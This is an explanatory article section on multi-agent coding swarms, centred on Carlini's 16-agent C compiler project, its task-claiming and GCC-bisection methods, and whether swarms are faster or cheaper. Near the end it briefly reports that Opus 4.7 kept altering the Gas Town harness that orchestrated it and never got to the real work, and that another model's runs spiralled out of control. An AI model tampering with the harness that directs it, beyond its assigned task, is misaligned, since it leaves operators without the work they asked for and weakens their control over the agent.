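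### Sixteen agents and one C compiler

Anthropic's best-known project of this kind used fewer agents and much less organisation. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher there, had 16 agents running Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust and can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three types of processor.

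The team had no lead agent, and its members exchanged no messages. They worked as follows:

1. An agent copies the project into its own container, an isolated environment on a computer.
2. It claims a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If another agent has already claimed the task, Git rejects the second claim, and that agent has to choose something else.
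3. It does the work, merges the other agents' changes into its copy, sends back the result and deletes the text file.
4. The harness ends the session and starts a new one with an empty conversation.

Locks had failed for Cursor's agents, which all locked the same file, so one slow agent held up the rest. Carlini's agents each locked a different task, so they didn't have to wait for each other.

This worked as long as there were plenty of separate tasks. Early on, each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent could try to compile a different small program. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is effectively one huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

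The team was stuck because all the agents were doing the same thing, and adding more of the same kind would have made the problem worse. This wasn't a cognitive deadlock, since each agent could fix the bug it was working on. Lin had seen something similar on the browser project. When Cursor required every commit to be error-free, one small mistake stopped the whole swarm, and many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with each other's work. Lin's solution was to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and leave the final clean-up to a later pass.

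Carlini couldn't do that, since one miscompiled file can stop the whole kernel from working. The solution was a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler known to work on Linux, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault lay outside that selection. If it broke, the test program compiled some of the selected files with GCC instead, to narrow down the faulty ones.

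Suppose the agents' compiler got 20 of 1,000 files wrong. Before the change, every agent faced a broken kernel and found the same fault first. If each agent instead tests its own random 50 files, it gets one faulty file on average, and the chance that two given agents both test a particular faulty file is only 1 in 400. The agents can therefore work on different bugs at the same time. Random selections are worse at finding pairs of files that fail only together, and Carlini had to search for those separately.

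A person found this solution, and it depended on having a compiler that already worked. A project without such a reference would need another way to split the problem.

Toward the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests that blocked such changes, but still couldn't get the agents to remove several limitations, including that the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with all of GCC's optimisation turned off, and that it needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, so the 16 agents would not have been enough without a better model.

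### Sooner, further or cheaper

Neither company reports results for a single agent working on the same project with the same budget. Cursor compared two swarms, and Carlini reports results only for the team. Such projects could support three claims, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**The most plausible claim is that a swarm finishes sooner.** One agent running Carlini's 2,000 sessions one after another would have needed about 32 weeks instead of two, minus any time the team spent duplicating work. Lyu and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale in their long runs. Speed still depends on the design, as the old SQLite swarm showed.

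Patrick McKenzie, a software writer who advises the payments company Stripe, gives a different reason for saving time. *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), an essay on his site Kalzumeus, describes waiting on a single Claude Code agent and managing only two or three at once by hand. Grimm, a tool at the hedge fund Situational Awareness, runs from two to more than a hundred Claude agents that can message each other, and users can add more by sending a short text to a manager agent. McKenzie consults for the fund, which has a large stake in Anthropic, and the essay's praise for Grimm is based on personal experience.

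There is only weak evidence that a swarm can finish a project that one agent can't. The best evidence is Opus 4.5's failure on the browser, but that agent had almost no harness, and a later agent guided by a human built a simple browser in three days. In Carlini's project, every session started with an empty conversation and picked up the work from files, so one agent could in principle have run the same sessions in sequence. The project therefore doesn't show that the work needed sixteen agents at once.

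**Value for money.** Cursor's cost figures show that cheap workers can make a swarm much cheaper. The saving comes from the price and number of tokens, so a single lead with one cheap helper might get some of it too. In controlled tests on whole programs, teams mostly made small gains at a much higher cost, and neither design won consistently when both had spent the same. Carlini compares the $20,000 with what human programmers would have charged, which is a fair way to judge the project but not the choice to use many agents.

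These bills also leave out the cost of the engineers who build the harness and may have to rebuild it when the model changes. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, the programmer Steve Yegge (2026) says that Gas Town, his orchestrator for running many coding agents, worked "brilliantly" up to Opus 4.6 but stopped working well with Opus 4.7. He says the new model kept trying to adjust Gas Town itself and never got to the real work. He mentions other problems too, but calls this the final straw.

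Yegge's next harness, Wheelhouse, runs many more agents, but Yegge built it for private use and now thinks that reusable harnesses don't work. Cursor ran into the same difficulty when it tried to use GPT-5.6 Sol as the frontier model in the SQLite experiment. The model took emphasised wording in the prompts more literally than the other models did, and its runs spiralled out of control. Cursor didn't have time to rewrite the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead.
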